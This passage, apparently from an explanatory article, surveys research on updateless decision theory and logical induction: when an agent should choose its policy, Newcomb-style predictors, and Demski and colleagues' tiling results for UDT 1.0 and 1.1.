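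The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and average about 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 1,000,050 dollars. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always take one box.

### How early to decide

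Nobody has a principled way to choose f. The prices are chaotic if f picks a day that is too early, and they already reflect the fact the agent should ignore if the day is too late. A slower-growing f lets the agent ignore facts that are easier to compute, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski himself calls the method "a dirty trick" that offers no insight. It probably also fails at the troll's bridge, because as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds the proof that crossing is disastrous.

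Sometimes even the first day may be too late for an agent to choose its policy. Suppose someone runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers, which is bad for the agent but less bad than never existing. The agent should choose its policy before it can work out that it exists, but it can't do this if its axioms already describe the agent itself or what it observes.

In a comment, Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage, day f(f(n)), to decide how to use day f(n). But this still leaves the choice of f open.

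*Doubts about Updatelessness* recommends learning everything that the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy. Suppose that a mugging again pays $2 on a 1 and costs $1 on a 0, and that the agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the first with 75% probability. Always paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Paying only if the second bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625, so the agent does better by looking. This is true only if the predictor leaves the second bit as it is when considering what the agent would have done. Demski and colleagues make the same point about a biased coin that the agent sees tossed several times beforehand. Applying this advice to computations would require specifying which mathematical facts the predictor holds fixed.

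*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes a method that needs no early stage and instead scores each strategy by its average result over a sequence of problems. If the predictor asks for $100 when a digit of pi is even and offers $10,000 when it is odd, paying gains an average of about $4,950 over consecutive digits. But if the sequence contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, even though the agent faces the same situation whenever the predictor asks. The result depends on the sequence, just as UDT's result depends on the prior. The method also assumes that one already knows what would have happened if the agent had followed a different strategy.

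There is also an argument for waiting. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, an early plan may not cover what the agent later encounters, and under certain assumptions logical inductors come to believe that it is better to think longer before deciding. The post adds that those assumptions hide all the interesting philosophy. They can't hold in every problem, since the agent that simulates its predictor does worse by thinking longer.

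By 2019, Demski doubted the ideal itself. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he writes that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. For UDT to work well here, the early beliefs would have to reflect at least their own unreliability, which logical induction doesn't ensure. Another problem is that when two updateless agents meet, each wants to commit first so that the other has to respond, which Demski describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He still thought that agents should be updateless about what they observe, and suggested that they might learn from experience when to be updateless about computations.

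### Would the agent keep its decision theory?

An agent that always wanted to bind its later self would eventually rewrite its code, so one test of a decision theory is whether an agent using it would want to keep it. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. In a 2025 paper, they prove tiling results for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, and UDT 1.0, which chooses a response to one observation at a time.

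The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that it is on its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 chooses red if it thinks the probability that it presses green on the other turn is below 1/3.

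The result for UDT 1.1 assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves rewriting the agent's code, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting anything. Both policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

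The paper proves a theorem for UDT 1.0 in which the agent knows only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do. The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and may not force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it knew that choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move.

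These theorems assume the agent has a coherent prior, which a logical inductor lacks. Demski had worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors, but the 2025 paper calls the result "not a very good one", and the work produced no such theorem. The paper sketches a way to proceed. An agent that is updateless about computations needs a list of things it might learn by thinking, and the natural candidates are its possible future lists of prices. However, a statement specifying a full list of prices is longer than any statement the market trades at the time.

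Eisenstat proposed assigning probabilities to these long statements separately, in an unpublished construction that the paper describes. The probabilities must make today's price of each statement equal the weighted average of its possible prices tomorrow. If φ is priced at 0.60 today and will be priced at either 0.90 or 0.40 tomorrow, the list with 0.90 must have probability 0.4 and the list with 0.40 must have probability 0.6. Learning the new prices then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update, so the agent has something like a prior. But the constraints also allow the inductor to assign probability 1 to its prices never changing, in which case any change has probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints would lead to a theorem for UDT 1.0.

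A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption about later choices by letting the agent misjudge their value, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. If the claim is correct, the theorem becomes more realistic for agents that decide repeatedly, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a small error on any single decision.

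Some work on trust now leaves out updatelessness. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with this research, mentions a limited result for agents based on logical induction, which he hoped to improve using ideas from his work with Soto. More recently, *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. The project covers only agents that update on what they learn.
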